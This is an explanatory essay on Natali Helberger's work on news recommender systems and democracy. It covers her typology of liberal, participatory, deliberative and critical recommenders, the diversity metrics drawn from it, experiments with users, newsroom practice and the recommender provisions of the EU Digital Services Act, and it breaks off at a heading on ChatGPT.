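# Natali Helberger on news recommenders, generative AI and democratic values

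## What should a news recommender do for democracy, according to Helberger?

Natali Helberger is Distinguished University Professor of Law and Digital Technology at the University of Amsterdam and a board member of its Institute for Information Law (IViR). She studies how software that selects the news affects democracy, and how newsrooms and lawmakers should respond. She studied law in Berlin and took her doctorate in Amsterdam with a 2005 thesis on access to digital broadcasting, according to her Internet Policy Review author profile, *Natali Helberger*. She is also scientific director of AlgoSoc, a research programme on the algorithmic society, and a co-founder of the AI, Media & Democracy Lab. Her best-known theory came out of PersoNews, a project for which the European Research Council awarded her 1.5 million euros over five years, according to IViR's *ERC grant for Prof. Dr. Natali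 Helberger*. Under the plan on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, two postdocs would do the empirical work, two doctoral students the legal analysis, and Helberger the democratic theory.

### Recommenders, exposure and the bubble

A news recommender is software that chooses and ranks news items for a reader. It may select articles like those the reader has read before, articles that similar readers liked, or articles that fit what the publisher knows about the reader. Working systems usually mix these methods. In some systems the reader sets the criteria, while in others the publisher sets them and infers the reader's tastes from behaviour. Personalisation need not cover a whole site. Eskens (2022), in *Regulating News Recommender Systems in Light of the Rule of Law*, describes the Dutch news app NU.nl, which opens on a front page that is the same for everyone and keeps personal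 recommendations in a separate section.

Media law has traditionally focused on supply, meaning the number of owners and channels and the range of programmes. Exposure diversity is the variety of topics, views and voices that people actually meet. It can be narrow even when supply is wide, since a country may have hundreds of outlets while most of its citizens look at two. The worry that recommenders widen this gap is known as the filter bubble, a term the writer Eli Pariser popularised in 2011 for personalised selection that shows people only what fits their existing interests and views. Fears of a splintering public are older, but in Helberger's account recommenders add new concerns, because readers often have no hand in the selection and cannot see how it works, and feedback loops can reinforce old prejudices.

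### From programme guides to theories of democracy

In *Diversity by design* (2011), Helberger started with television. More channels had ended scarcity, but viewers could no longer weigh everything on offer and might stick to a few familiar programmes. A democratic government cannot order people to watch what is good for them, but she argued that it can take an interest in the tools they use to choose. The European Court of Human Rights has held that freedom of expression may require positive measures from the state. Her example of such a tool was the electronic programme guide, the on-screen menu that lists and increasingly recommends broadcasts.

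What such a guide should do depends on why diverse exposure matters, and Helberger offered four reasons. If the aim is for people to discover how others think, the guide can show programmes from other political or cultural perspectives beside the one a viewer has picked, or gently suggest something else to a viewer who watches 80 per cent sport. If the aim is public debate, it can give prominence to public broadcasters, or to minority channels that few people find. If the aim is personal autonomy, no free choice is wrong, and even the wish to remain uninformed deserves respect. The fourth reason was serendipity, or useful surprise, for which the Dutch guide iFanzy already had a "surprise me" function. Helberger tentatively favoured leaving exposure to users and chance. She thought it would become ever harder to steer audiences through policy in a market of unlimited supply.

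Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018), in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, applied the idea to search engines, social networks and news sites, and tied it to three theories of democracy. On the liberal view, diverse recommendations widen individual choice, and a filter bubble is a market failure that keeps people from things they would have wanted. On the deliberative view, diverse recommendations support reasoned public debate. On the view they call adversarial, which draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe among others, recommendations should bring dissent into a debate that elites dominate, and the designer has to give up neutrality. They found that existing software commonly followed the liberal ideal, while the deliberative one appeared mainly in research prototypes, such as a widget that told readers how politically balanced their reading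 was. The closest examples they found of the adversarial ideal were algorithms that promote little-known titles in order to sell them.

Helberger and her co-authors decline to choose among the three democratic ideals. They think the market would probably serve the liberal ideal and part of the deliberative one, and that public service or non-profit media could take on the rest. They are much firmer about how a recommender may nudge readers, that is, steer their choices without closing off the alternatives. Following a scheme by Hansen and Jespersen, they ask whether readers can see the nudge, and whether it makes them think or works on their habits. A visible prompt to reflect raises few objections. A new default that adds news categories readers never picked works on habit, so readers need a way to reset it. They rule out hidden manipulation of choices, even for a good cause.

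### The argument of 2019

Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, begins with two jobs that the media do in a democracy. They inform citizens, which includes watching the powerful, and they maintain a public forum where different opinions meet. Personalisation can help inform people by suiting the news to their different interests and levels of education. But it can also damage the forum, because if everyone gets the news that suits them, it becomes unclear where they will encounter each other. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how much each job matters, and theories of democracy disagree about that. Helberger therefore takes the theories one at a time and works out what kind of recommender would fit each.

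Helberger's argument depends on a premise she states only briefly, that democratic theory's standards for the media also apply to recommenders because recommenders are tools of the media. This seems right for a newspaper's own recommender. It is less obvious for a social network, which never took on the media's task, though she uses social networks as examples.

Suppose, then, a reader who spends most of his screen time on celebrity news.

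The liberal recommender optimises for autonomy, self-development and the dispersion of power. It rests on a theory of democracy in which citizens should vote sensibly but may otherwise read what they like. It follows users' preferences without nudging them, gives popular topics more room, brings in the main political issues around elections, and lets users change the settings or the logic behind the selection. Privacy matters most in this model, so users should be able to read anonymously or get recommendations based on data about articles instead of data about them. Helberger gives the example of a citizen who prefers cat videos and celebrity news, which she finds perfectly acceptable as long as the choice is free. That citizen can still get news of a crisis from the general part of the site.

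In liberal theory, filter bubbles can be surprisingly good for democracy. The theory asks little of ordinary citizens and compensates by giving experts a large part in defining issues before anyone has to decide them. A narrow feed that makes a knowledgeable citizen more knowledgeable is therefore an "expertise bubble" that benefits democracy. This argument works well for, say, a nurse who reads everything about hospital funding. It does little to defend a narrow feed of celebrity news, which can be justified only by the reader's autonomy.

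A participatory recommender, in Helberger's account, promotes inclusiveness, participation and active citizenship. It treats recommendation as a form of editing that draws attention to what citizens should know. It represents the main political viewpoints in proportion, adds background and commentary, and may use an emotional or even activist tone to get people involved. It also includes non-political items, so that people can reflect on the problems of daily life. Helberger says such a system could nudge a heavy consumer of celebrity news towards some political news, though she admits that the line between educating and manipulating that reader is fine. She also wants outlets to disclose their editorial logic so that the community can hold them to account. On this theory, a bubble that keeps people from ever learning of certain opinions does real harm, but Helberger thinks some bubbles can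 help marginalised people join forces and find the courage to speak.

Deliberative theory holds that people form their preferences through argument, so the deliberative recommender optimises for deliberation, tolerance, open-mindedness and a shared public sphere. It uses what it knows about a reader's opinions to find ones he has not met. It presents perspectives side by side and gives different groups equal space, whereas the participatory recommender gives them proportional space. It also prefers a calm tone and content from public broadcasters. The design includes personalised nudging, but filter bubbles, meaning feeds that shut out challenging voices, contradict the deliberative ideal. Helberger does not apply the example of the celebrity reader to this type of recommender, but it would presumably start from his interest, perhaps with a star's libel case and two opposed commentaries on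 press freedom. It would also need to know a good deal about what he believes. Helberger writes that privacy has to be balanced against the benefits of better informing people, but she gives no rule for doing so.

The critical recommender is meant to unsettle the reader. It gives prominence to minority and marginalised voices, actively nudges readers, and favours provocative and emotional content over polite, moderate contributions. Our reader might get the celebrity story as told by people whom the coverage usually ignores or caricatures (again an extrapolation). Bubbles that shelter marginalised people are more acceptable under this theory than under any other, but the recommender should challenge those that keep the majority comfortable. Helberger doesn't discuss privacy specifically for this type. She thinks it is unlikely to arise under normal market conditions and suggests it to campaign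 groups and public service media.

Helberger works out three types of recommender and says a fourth is only "hinted at". She concludes that there is no gold standard. The feed that respects the celebrity reader's freedom under liberal theory neglects him under participatory theory, and a deliberative democrat may find a rousing participatory feed too heated. So a finding such as "this algorithm narrows what people read" is not enough to establish whether the algorithm harms democracy.

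### What the framework rules out, and who gets to choose

Helberger's framework excludes a fair number of recommenders, although it can seem to approve any design that suits some theory of democracy. She places liberal recommenders on social media platforms, but she attaches demanding conditions to the label. The system has to capture what people really want, and a click is weak evidence of that. Readers need other sources of political information. Advertisers and political parties must not influence the selection, and nobody may deliberately exclude an opinion. She regards a pre-selected feed that readers can neither understand nor adjust as suspicious on liberal grounds, and she calls it a serious threat when control over data gives a few companies opinion power, the ability to influence how public opinion forms. Many engagement-driven feeds would fail these conditions, and the 2018 ban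 on hidden manipulation adds a further limit.

Helberger's typology is weaker at preventing rationalisation. A publisher that chases clicks can claim afterwards that it was following the liberal theory of democracy, because the typology does not require anyone to name a theory in advance or say what would count as failure. Helberger's later work on diversity metrics partly addresses this problem.

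In 2019 Helberger wrote that the media themselves may choose the type of recommender, each according to its mission. Quality newspapers might prefer the participatory type and public broadcasters the deliberative one. She gives the state a more indirect role. In 2011 she thought governments probably should not decide what counts as diverse enough, and the 2018 paper gives policymakers the task of offering guidance and perhaps making sure that every kind of exposure diversity exists somewhere in the media system. Eskens, a legal scholar who has written with Helberger, goes further and argues that a law on how news media rank their stories would interfere directly with media freedom. If research showed that tabloid recommenders did harm, she would rather fund good journalism than regulate bad journalism. She does not extend that freedom to social media, and Helberger has separate proposals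 for what the law should require of platforms.

Readers fare worst in this arrangement. The liberal type lets them choose how their feed selects stories. In the other three, someone else decides what they ought to see, and they can only complain or leave. Choosing a theory of democracy for a few million people is a political act, and the framework includes little about how those people could contest the choice.

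### Sax and the case for conflict

In *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, Marijn Sax (2022) draws on agonism, a theory he thinks the field has neglected. Mouffe's version holds that political conflicts have no rational solution. Liberty and equality conflict, and every settlement between them favours some people and excludes others, while appearing to be common sense. Democracy should therefore keep such settlements open to challenge. It should also turn antagonism, in which opponents see each other as enemies to destroy, into agonism, in which they see each other as adversaries with a right to take part. In Sax's pandemic example, an agonistic public sphere would make room for passionate and anti-establishment voices on Covid policy, but not for the claim that those in power are criminals out to harm the population, because that claim denies the other side any legitimacy.

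Much of this was already in Helberger's work. Her 2011 article mentions radical pluralism, and the 2018 paper gives the agonistic view its own section, but the 2019 paper reduces it, for lack of space, to the critical sketch. Sax, who thanks Helberger for comments on his drafts, accepts that the sketch's two main proposals, more marginalised voices and more emotional or provocative content, are in the spirit of agonism. He objects that the sketch sets no limit, since a feed full of provocation about immigration could turn adversaries back into enemies. One remedy would be to estimate how much provocation each reader can take, but he concedes that nobody could yet do this reliably. Somebody would also have to decide where agonism ends and antagonism begins, and agonists distrust that kind of power.

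His other demand concerns the recommender itself. He wants to know who inside a news organisation sets the algorithm, what power the organisation gains from its growing store of reader data, and whether outsiders can see enough to object. A feed can include many minority voices even if outsiders can't see how it works. Helberger does discuss opacity and concentrated power, but under the participatory and liberal headings, so the critical type as she drew it meets agonism's demands about content but few of its demands about control. How much a full agonistic type would add is open to dispute. Sax reports Lincoln Dahlberg's objection that Mouffe reads the deliberative philosopher Jürgen Habermas too narrowly, and that Habermas's theory has room for contestation and passionate speech. If Dahlberg is right, the deliberative and critical recommenders are more alike than the typology suggests.

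### How real is the filter bubble?

Helberger's judgments about filter bubbles apply only if filter bubbles exist, and she has long had doubts about that. She co-wrote a 2016 article in Internet Policy Review, "Should we worry about filter bubbles?", and the 2018 paper cites earlier work of hers for the view that evidence often fails to support the fear. It also cites a study of a film recommender in which people who followed the recommendations were later more likely to get diverse suggestions than people who did not. *Do not blame it on the algorithm* (Möller, Trilling and colleagues, 2018), which Helberger also co-wrote, tested how several recommender systems affect the diversity of content, and its title suggests that it did not find the algorithms at fault.

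Later assessments mostly agree. Eskens, citing a Reuters Institute literature review, wrote in 2022 that research consistently finds filter bubbles much smaller and rarer than people think, though recommenders can still encourage selective exposure. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) calls the evidence mixed. It cites a well-known Facebook study in which the algorithm cut people's exposure to opposing views by 5 to 8 per cent, and their own choices cut it by more. The debate continues. The bibliography of *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, a survey from January 2026, includes a systematic review of whether the bubble is "fact or fallacy" and a paper titled "Echo chamber? What echo chamber?"

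These results make the problem somewhat less urgent, but the typology still applies, because a deliberative newspaper may want to broaden its readers' horizons even if no algorithm has narrowed them. The results also change the relative importance of the types. If people narrow their horizons mainly through their own choices, a liberal recommender that follows those choices will preserve the narrowness, and only the types that nudge readers would work against it.

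The studies are limited as evidence about news. Many are correlational, readers who take up recommendations differ from those who don't, and platforms rarely publish the experiments that could separate the effects of recommendations from readers' existing habits. Eskens mentions BUZZ, a fully personalised app from the German tabloid *Bild*, and says that nobody knows how relying on such an app affects its readers. The liberal remedy, giving readers control over their feed, also has little evidence behind it. According to *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), earlier research simulated user-controlled recommenders instead of studying real ones.

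## Can these democratic values be measured and built into a recommender?

Engineers who want a diverse list of recommendations usually measure how much its items differ from one another. A common metric, intra-list distance, compares every pair of items by topic or wording and averages the differences. This suits an ambiguous search, since someone who types "orange" may want the colour, the fruit or the Dutch royal family. But a news list of a football report, a recipe and a film review would also score very well, even if there was an election and none of them mentioned it.

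Lawyers and political theorists care about what diversity is for. A mix of opinions may foster tolerance or inform voters, for example, but two articles can differ in every word without doing either. In *Diversity in news recommendations* (2021), Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues including Helberger called for interdisciplinary research because each discipline has its own concept of diversity.

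Helberger had by then joined a more practical project, *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020), which derived five metrics from the four types of recommender in her 2019 paper. The lead author, Sanne Vrijenhoek, worked at Helberger's institute, and the team included communication scientists and a researcher from the broadcaster RTL Nederland. They wanted to measure normative diversity, meaning how well a list of recommendations serves a democratic purpose and not only how much its items differ. They also wanted designers to work towards this kind of diversity from the start, an approach known as values-based design.

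### The five metrics

Calibration measures how far the recommendations differ from what a reader has read before. The score is 0 when each topic takes up the same share of the recommendations as of the reader's history, and rises as the shares diverge. The proposal is to calibrate style and complexity as well, so that someone who knows politics but not medicine gets demanding articles on politics and simpler ones on medicine.

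Fragmentation measures how little different readers' lists have in common. Software first groups articles about the same event into "story chains". It then compares two readers' lists from the top down, giving more weight to the top places. A score of 0 means both readers get the same stories, and 1 means they share none. The system's overall score is the average over all pairs of readers. A million readers would require about 500 billion comparisons, so the paper suggests sampling.

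Activation measures emotional intensity, on the theory that emotion moves people to act. A sentiment tool rates each article from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the article's intensity is that score without its sign. The metric compares the average intensity of the recommended list with that of the pool, which is every article the system could have chosen.

Of the other two metrics, Representation measures how closely the mix of opinions in the list matches a target mix. Alternative Voices measures how often people from minority or marginalised groups appear in the list, relative to how often they appear in the pool.

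Each type of recommender has its own targets, and a dash means that the authors set none:

| Type | Calibration (topic) | Calibration (style) | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative Voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | close to the reader | close to the reader | high | – | – | – |
| Participatory | further from the reader | close to the reader | low | medium | mirrors the pool | medium |
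| Deliberative | – | – | low | low | equal shares | – |
| Critical | – | – | – | high | inverted shares | high |

The paper's targets follow Helberger's typology closely, except for an inconsistency in the critical type. The text gives low Fragmentation as the target there, but the table leaves that field empty. The celebrity feed from her 2019 argument would be almost perfectly calibrated to its reader, which counts as a success only under the liberal type.

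### One list, three scores

The formula for Representation is a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

Representation = Σ p(o) × log( p(o) / q(o) )

Here p(o) is the share that opinion o should have, q(o) is the share it has in the recommended list, and the sum runs over all opinions. A perfect match gives 0. If an opinion is missing from the list, the formula divides by zero, so the paper uses a close approximation of q that avoids this.

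Suppose that 60 per cent of the opinions in a pool of articles about a new motorway are in favour, 30 per cent are against, and 10 per cent are for a railway instead. If the recommended list has the same shares, p and q are equal, so every logarithm is 0 and the score is 0. A participatory recommender should mirror the pool in this way.

For a deliberative recommender, the target is a third each. With natural logarithms, the score is ⅓ × (ln(0.333/0.6) + ln(0.333/0.3) + ln(0.333/0.1)), or ⅓ × (−0.59 + 0.11 + 1.20), which is about 0.24.

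A critical recommender needs inverted shares, but the paper doesn't specify how to invert them. One simple way is to swap the largest and the smallest, which makes the target 10, 30 and 60 per cent. The score is then 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.90. Making the shares proportional to 1/0.6, 1/0.3 and 1/0.1 would be equally reasonable, and gives a score of about 1.01.

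So the same list is perfect by one theory of democracy and poor by another. If the editors changed it to equal shares, it would score 0 on the deliberative target and 0.20 on the participatory one. These scores illustrate Helberger's conclusion that there is no gold standard.

The metrics also make it harder for publishers to pick a theory of democracy after the fact. Vrijenhoek and colleagues want a media company to choose its model together with the editorial team, look up that model's targets, and then decide how to trade them off against accuracy. A publisher that had declared itself deliberative could no longer defend its recommender by citing satisfied readers of celebrity news. But the paper sets no thresholds for "medium" and "high", and it lets a company adopt the deliberative model and then, for practical reasons, measure the balance of background and opinion pieces instead of opinions.

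### What the scores miss

Measuring representation requires software that can recognise opinions and tell which side they are on, which the authors call extremely complex even for humans. In the meantime, they suggest using political parties as a stand-in, but this would miss a good deal. For example, if a nurse and a hospital manager disagree about funding, their views wouldn't count towards the score unless one of them spoke for a party.

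The reference point is also debatable. The authors write that a score of 0 means the list represents the opinions in society, but the formula compares the list with the pool of available articles. If a newsroom rarely covers railway supporters, a participatory recommender that mirrors the pool will repeat the neglect. The authors acknowledge this in general terms, warning that the metrics ignore bias in the pool. They also say that balance matters across all recommendations together, not within each list, yet they score each list and average the results. If one reader's list splits 90 to 10 between two opinions and another's splits 10 to 90, the lists are balanced in total, but their average score against equal shares is 0.51. A deliberative democrat may well prefer scoring each list, since neither reader in this example meets much disagreement.

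The Alternative Voices metric has the most serious problems. It requires someone to decide who belongs to a minority, and the paper cites research showing that automatic gender classification systematically misclassifies transgender people. The paper then assumes, for the sake of the formula, that a proper method exists. The metric also counts mentions, so an article about asylum seekers that quotes only ministers would raise the score.

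One sentence in the paper also reverses the meaning of the score. The formula divides the share of the pool's minority mentions that reach the list by the same share for the majority. If the pool mentions 100 minority and 900 majority people, and the list mentions 20 and 80, the score is (20/100) / (80/900), or 2.25. A score above 1 therefore means that the list over-represents minorities, and a programmer who followed the mistaken sentence would promote the majority instead.

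Activation has a milder form of the same problem, because it measures emotional wording rather than readers' emotions. The authors note that anger makes some people act and others turn away. They concede that all five metrics simplify concepts that social scientists have disputed for decades, and they present the metrics as a starting point for discussion.

### RADio and its successors

Of the five metrics, only Fragmentation took the order of the list into account. But order strongly affected what people read in the experiment behind *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026), where top-ranked articles received 17.8 per cent of all clicks and bottom-ranked ones 7.8 per cent. A publisher could balance its list perfectly and still put every dissenting view at the bottom, where readers are less likely to click on it.

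Vrijenhoek returned to the problem in 2022 with RADio, a framework she developed with four co-authors, not including Helberger. It can give lower positions less weight, and it puts all the metrics on one scale from 0 (no divergence) to 1 (maximum divergence), whereas the Kullback-Leibler formula has no upper limit. Neither end of the scale is good or bad in itself, as *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) points out. In the same click experiment, clicks also depended on like counts. Articles with the lowest counts got 7.2 per cent of clicks and those with the highest got 21 per cent, but none of the five metrics covers the popularity figures beside a headline.

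Newer systems can change these scores. *D-RDW* (2025) presents a recommender that selects articles by random walks and gets the top result on almost all RADio metrics in tests on Danish data. Because the dataset covers parties and sentiments unevenly, the paper aims for a large distance from it. The 2020 paper had warned that maximising distance is not enough, and the motorway example shows why. By the original formula, a list that gives 98 per cent to the majority opinion and 1 per cent to each of the others lies 0.96 from the pool, further than a list with inverted shares, which lies 0.90 away. This is more an objection to reading the scores alone than to D-RDW, which lets designers aim for particular metrics. The paper's comparison also includes accuracy values below 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 amounts to guessing, and the paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of news.

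Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, worked with frames, the angles from which articles tell a story. A report on immigration, for example, may focus on crime, jobs or fairness. Their system adds two scores for each article, based on how well it matches the reader's interests and how closely its frame resembles those the reader usually clicks on. Giving the frame score a negative weight favours unfamiliar frames. Exposure to frames that readers had not clicked on before rose by up to 50 per cent. However, the software that identifies the frames was right 67 per cent of the time on its American test articles and 53 per cent on Portuguese ones. It was especially weak on morality, fairness and quality of life, frames that are nearly essential to a critical recommender.

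The metrics have changed meaning. *Democratizing News Recommenders* defines Alternative Voices as the divergence between the frames on offer and those in the reader's history. This is sensible to measure and far easier than identifying minorities, but a system could now score well on Alternative Voices without quoting anyone from a marginalised group.

### Do readers change?

All these results describe lists of recommendations. In *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (2022), Heitz, Lischka and colleagues studied people in Switzerland who used such lists for five weeks. Their app carried articles from six German-language outlets across the political spectrum and hid which outlet each came from. Participants answered more than 20 political questions, which placed them on a left-right scale and a liberal-conservative scale. An article's position was the weighted average of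 its readers' positions. One group got articles close to their own views, another got a mix modelled on Helberger's participatory recommender, and a large control group got the newest articles first.

The final sample had 151 people, 28 of them in the diverse group. The average distance between reader and article was largest in the diverse group, at 0.43, compared with 0.35 in the control group and 0.21 in the narrow group. People in the diverse group found the news about as useful as the others did. They were more likely to say that they could relate to opinions unlike their own, especially if they were conservative. Political knowledge and participation did not differ between the groups.

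The tolerance result is fragile. It comes from a single survey statement, which participants rated only at the end, and the researchers surveyed only the more active users, 151 of the 265 they had recruited. The effect may also have depended on readers' politics, so it is too simple to say that diverse news makes people more tolerant. Taken at face value, the regression coefficients imply that the diverse feed raised tolerance by about 1.4 points on a five-point scale for the most conservative readers, hardly changed it for those in the middle, and lowered it by about 1.1 points for the most liberal. With 28 people, however, the estimates for both extremes are very uncertain.

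Participants did not notice that their feeds differed in diversity. Heitz and colleagues suggest that hiding the experimental conditions may have prevented a backlash against opposing views. If they are right, this is a problem for Helberger, who rules out hidden nudges, because an app that openly told readers it was showing them more diverse news might not get the same result.

A second experiment took place during a state election in Lower Saxony, Germany. *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2023) compared 65 people who got news as published with 78 whose app prioritized news about small parties. According to *When Recommender Systems Select Political News*, a conference abstract on the experiment, such recommenders can increase knowledge about minority parties but do not change how people vote. For a deliberative democrat this is close to ideal,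 since people learned about more options and made up their own minds. A campaign group that built a critical recommender would probably be disappointed that votes did not change.

### Recommenders and political confidence

The participatory type of recommender is meant to produce active citizens, and people need some confidence to be politically active. Political scientists distinguish internal efficacy, the belief that one is competent in politics, from external efficacy, the belief that the political system responds to people. Jin Wan, a doctoral student whose supervisors include Helberger, studies how recommenders relate to both.

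For *Feeling Informed and Feeling Heard* (2026), Wan, Araujo and colleagues, including Helberger, surveyed a representative Dutch sample of 2,930 people about seven digital platforms. Frequent users of recommenders felt more competent in politics, apparently because they believed they saw more political information. They also thought the political system was more responsive, which was linked to seeing more opinions like their own. This second finding is a difficulty for deliberative theory, because the agreeable feeds it condemns were associated with feeling heard. But the survey measured perceptions at only one moment, so it cannot establish that recommenders made anyone more confident.

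The influence may well run the other way, from political efficacy to what people click on. Helberger also co-wrote *How does political efficacy condition clicks on politics?*, which IViR listed in September 2026. *How Political Efficacy Relates to Algorithmic Selection* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk Wan gave on the subject at a conference in June. The project used about 190 data packages that people donated from Google Discover, a feed selected entirely by an algorithm. Only 8.7 per cent of the 70,000 visited addresses were political, and 66 participants never clicked on politics. People with more of either kind of efficacy were more likely to click on it. Those with high internal efficacy also used more diverse sources, and their sources became more diverse over time, while those of people with low internal efficacy became less diverse.

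This is behavioural data, so it is better evidence of what people do than the survey, though the sample is much smaller. It suggests that a recommender that learns from clicks could widen the gap between confident and unconfident citizens even if it applies the same rule to everyone. None of the five metrics would detect this directly. Fragmentation compares what different readers get, but it doesn't measure who is losing interest. According to ASCoR's *The effects of algorithmic gatekeeping on individuals political efficacy*, Wan's doctoral project has a third phase to test how different recommender designs affect efficacy, which would be more directly relevant to Helberger's typology.

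### In the newsroom

Before a newsroom can choose a target for its recommender, its staff have to agree on what they value. Bastian, Helberger and Makhortykh (2021), in *Safeguarding the Journalistic DNA*, interviewed journalists, data scientists and product managers at two quality newspapers, one Dutch and one Swiss. The interviewees stressed different values, but across professions they regarded some, including transparency and usability, as preconditions for a good recommender. Such values are easier to agree on than a theory of democracy, and staff at these two papers are probably more open to this discussion than those in most newsrooms.

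Financial pressure need not keep publishers from building these values into a recommender. Bodó (2019), in *Selling News to Audiences*, interviewed 16 people at European public broadcasters and commercial quality media and found that these organisations wanted personalisation to build long-term loyalty more than quick clicks. More diverse recommendations need not reduce clicks either. Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026), in *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, ran a two-week test on the Dutch site NU.nl, whose editors had worried that personalisation might narrow the range of topics. The click rate rose from 11.61 to 11.91 per cent with a method that removed articles whose text closely resembled others in the list, but fell to 10.74 per cent with one that took articles from each section in turn.

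In a follow-up survey with 366 responses, readers rated the list without near-duplicates as more relevant but not more varied. The test also shows how far practice is from the democratic metrics, because it measured text similarity and the number of topics. A list with football, film and the economy could score well even if every political article in it took the same side. The researchers left out other diversity metrics, citing the demands of the live system and the effort of implementing them.

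Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) report more basic difficulties in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*. They built POPROX, a research platform that has sent subscribers a daily personalised newsletter of Associated Press articles since January 2025. The new service had no reading data, so they trained their model on a public dataset from elsewhere. The model takes only headlines as input and cannot use most of the information the agency supplies with each article. According to *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025), relying on public datasets holds back diversity in particular.

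The builders wanted subscribers to be able to choose topics that interested them, as many commercial apps allow, but could not find a news recommendation paper that used such choices. They settled on a workaround, which they judge partly by "taste-testing" the results. They also found little help in combining editors' choices with personal ones, because most research assumes a single ranked list and newspapers are organized into sections. Their weekly surveys, which could show whether readers benefit, got very few answers.

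The most troublesome finding for Helberger's programme is that methods for correcting bias, unfairness or lack of diversity can undo one another, because researchers usually develop them separately and many work by reordering the same list. A deliberative newspaper needs low Fragmentation, low Activation and equal Representation from a single ranking, and would have to work out for itself how to get all three.

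## What does she want European law to require of platforms and AI providers?

Helberger's theory leaves open which kind of recommender is best, so a law that stops a few companies from making that choice for everyone would fit it better than one that prescribes an ideal feed. She comes close to saying this in *The Political Power of Platforms* (2020), where she treats the power to decide which public values an algorithm should optimise for as part of a platform's opinion power. She wants to disperse that power and create countervailing powers. Her 2019 paper had already linked dispersed power to the liberal recommender. It is a fairly safe inference from these texts that she would also want the law to secure a real choice between feeds.

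### Opinion power

The German Federal Constitutional Court coined the term opinion power (*Meinungsmacht*) with the media in mind. Editors have this power because they choose stories and reach an audience, while platforms get it mainly from data about their users and tools that direct users' attention. A platform can sell this power to advertisers and parties or use it for itself, as Uber and Airbnb did when they mobilised their users against new laws regulating them. Helberger also describes a "systemic opinion power", the power to make others dependent. For example, a newspaper that needs a platform to reach its readers is in a weak position to investigate that platform.

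She therefore objected to the platform laws of the time. France had just adopted a law that could oblige platforms to remove certain content within an hour, and the UK was planning a broad duty of care. Such laws make platforms more accountable, but in her view they also increase platforms' power by confirming them as the governors of online speech. She suggested separating social infrastructure from the distribution of content, spreading control over algorithms, and regulating political advertising online. She acknowledged that the lack of a good way to measure opinion power online was a major obstacle.

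The objection is persuasive about who gains authority but less persuasive about what to do in the meantime, since a platform with no duties still ranks and removes posts, with less supervision. Some of her evidence is also weak. She quotes Mark Zuckerberg's remark that the candidate with the largest and most engaged Facebook following usually wins. But popular candidates would attract more followers anyway, and Facebook had an interest in politicians believing the remark.

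### Recommenders in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's general law on online platforms. Article 29 of the Commission's proposal would have required very large platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders. Helberger, van Drunen and colleagues (2021) discussed the potential of Article 29 to address the effects of recommenders on users and society in *Regulation of news recommenders in the Digital Services Act*. The subtitle, "empowering David against the Very Large Online Goliath", implies that transparency is not enough and that the weaker party also needs some power of its own.

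ARTICLE 19's *Regulation of recommender systems in the EU's Digital Services Act* (2021) called for exposure diversity, more user choice and the unbundling of hosting from curation, so that the company storing people's posts would not automatically rank them too. Helberger had suggested a similar separation in 2020. In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, Szymielewicz (2026) recalls that her organisation, the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, fought for an amendment that would have forced very large platforms to allow third-party recommenders. A public broadcaster could then have offered a deliberative feed on Facebook, for example.

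The law the EU adopted in 2022 is more modest. Article 27 extends the duty to explain the main parameters beyond the very large platforms. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and appear in the terms and conditions, in plain language, according to the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. In Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023), Gahntz and Pershan doubt that the terms and conditions are the best place for the explanation, and they find "main parameters" ambiguous. They also want platforms to publish the metrics their recommenders optimise for, as the German broadcaster ZDF has done for its streaming services.

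Article 27 may help the celebrity reader discover that his feed depends mostly on his own clicks, but it does not entitle him to a different feed. A platform must make it easy to switch between options only if it offers more than one.

Article 38 requires only the largest platforms and search engines, which Peers (2026) describes as those reaching 10 per cent of the EU population each month, to offer an alternative. Each of their recommenders must have at least one option that does not rely on profiling. This provides the privacy that a liberal recommender requires but does little for the other types. A deliberative recommender, for instance, depends on information about a reader's opinions, so it could hardly be the option without profiling.

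In practice, Szymielewicz writes, the alternative feeds are chronological or show what is trending, and no platform makes them the default. Few people choose them, and many of those who do switch back. She cites a warning from the Knight-Georgetown Institute that companies can then claim users prefer feeds built for engagement. That claim would prove little, because users have compared the usual feed only with a poor alternative and have never seen a good participatory or deliberative one.

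Articles 34 and 35 are more ambitious. They require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to rights or society, including to elections and media pluralism. Platforms must consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks and change the recommenders if necessary. These articles are the DSA's most direct route to a more democratic feed, but Helberger's 2020 objection also applies most strongly to them, because the company itself first decides what endangers democracy and then how to rank the news in response. Facebook had already done something similar on its own initiative before the 2020 US election, when it made dozens of temporary changes to its feed to slow inflammatory and misleading posts. According to Szymielewicz, outsiders still know very little about what it changed.

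The DSA adds independent auditors, data access for researchers, and fines. This supervision has been weak so far. Szymielewicz reports that the platforms' first risk assessments relied heavily on recycled material and neglected design. Peers notes that the Commission had issued its first non-compliance decision under the Act by February 2026. But the most prominent case linking a recommender to an election, an investigation of TikTok over Romania's 2024 presidential vote, was still open.

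### Three arguments about ChatGPT

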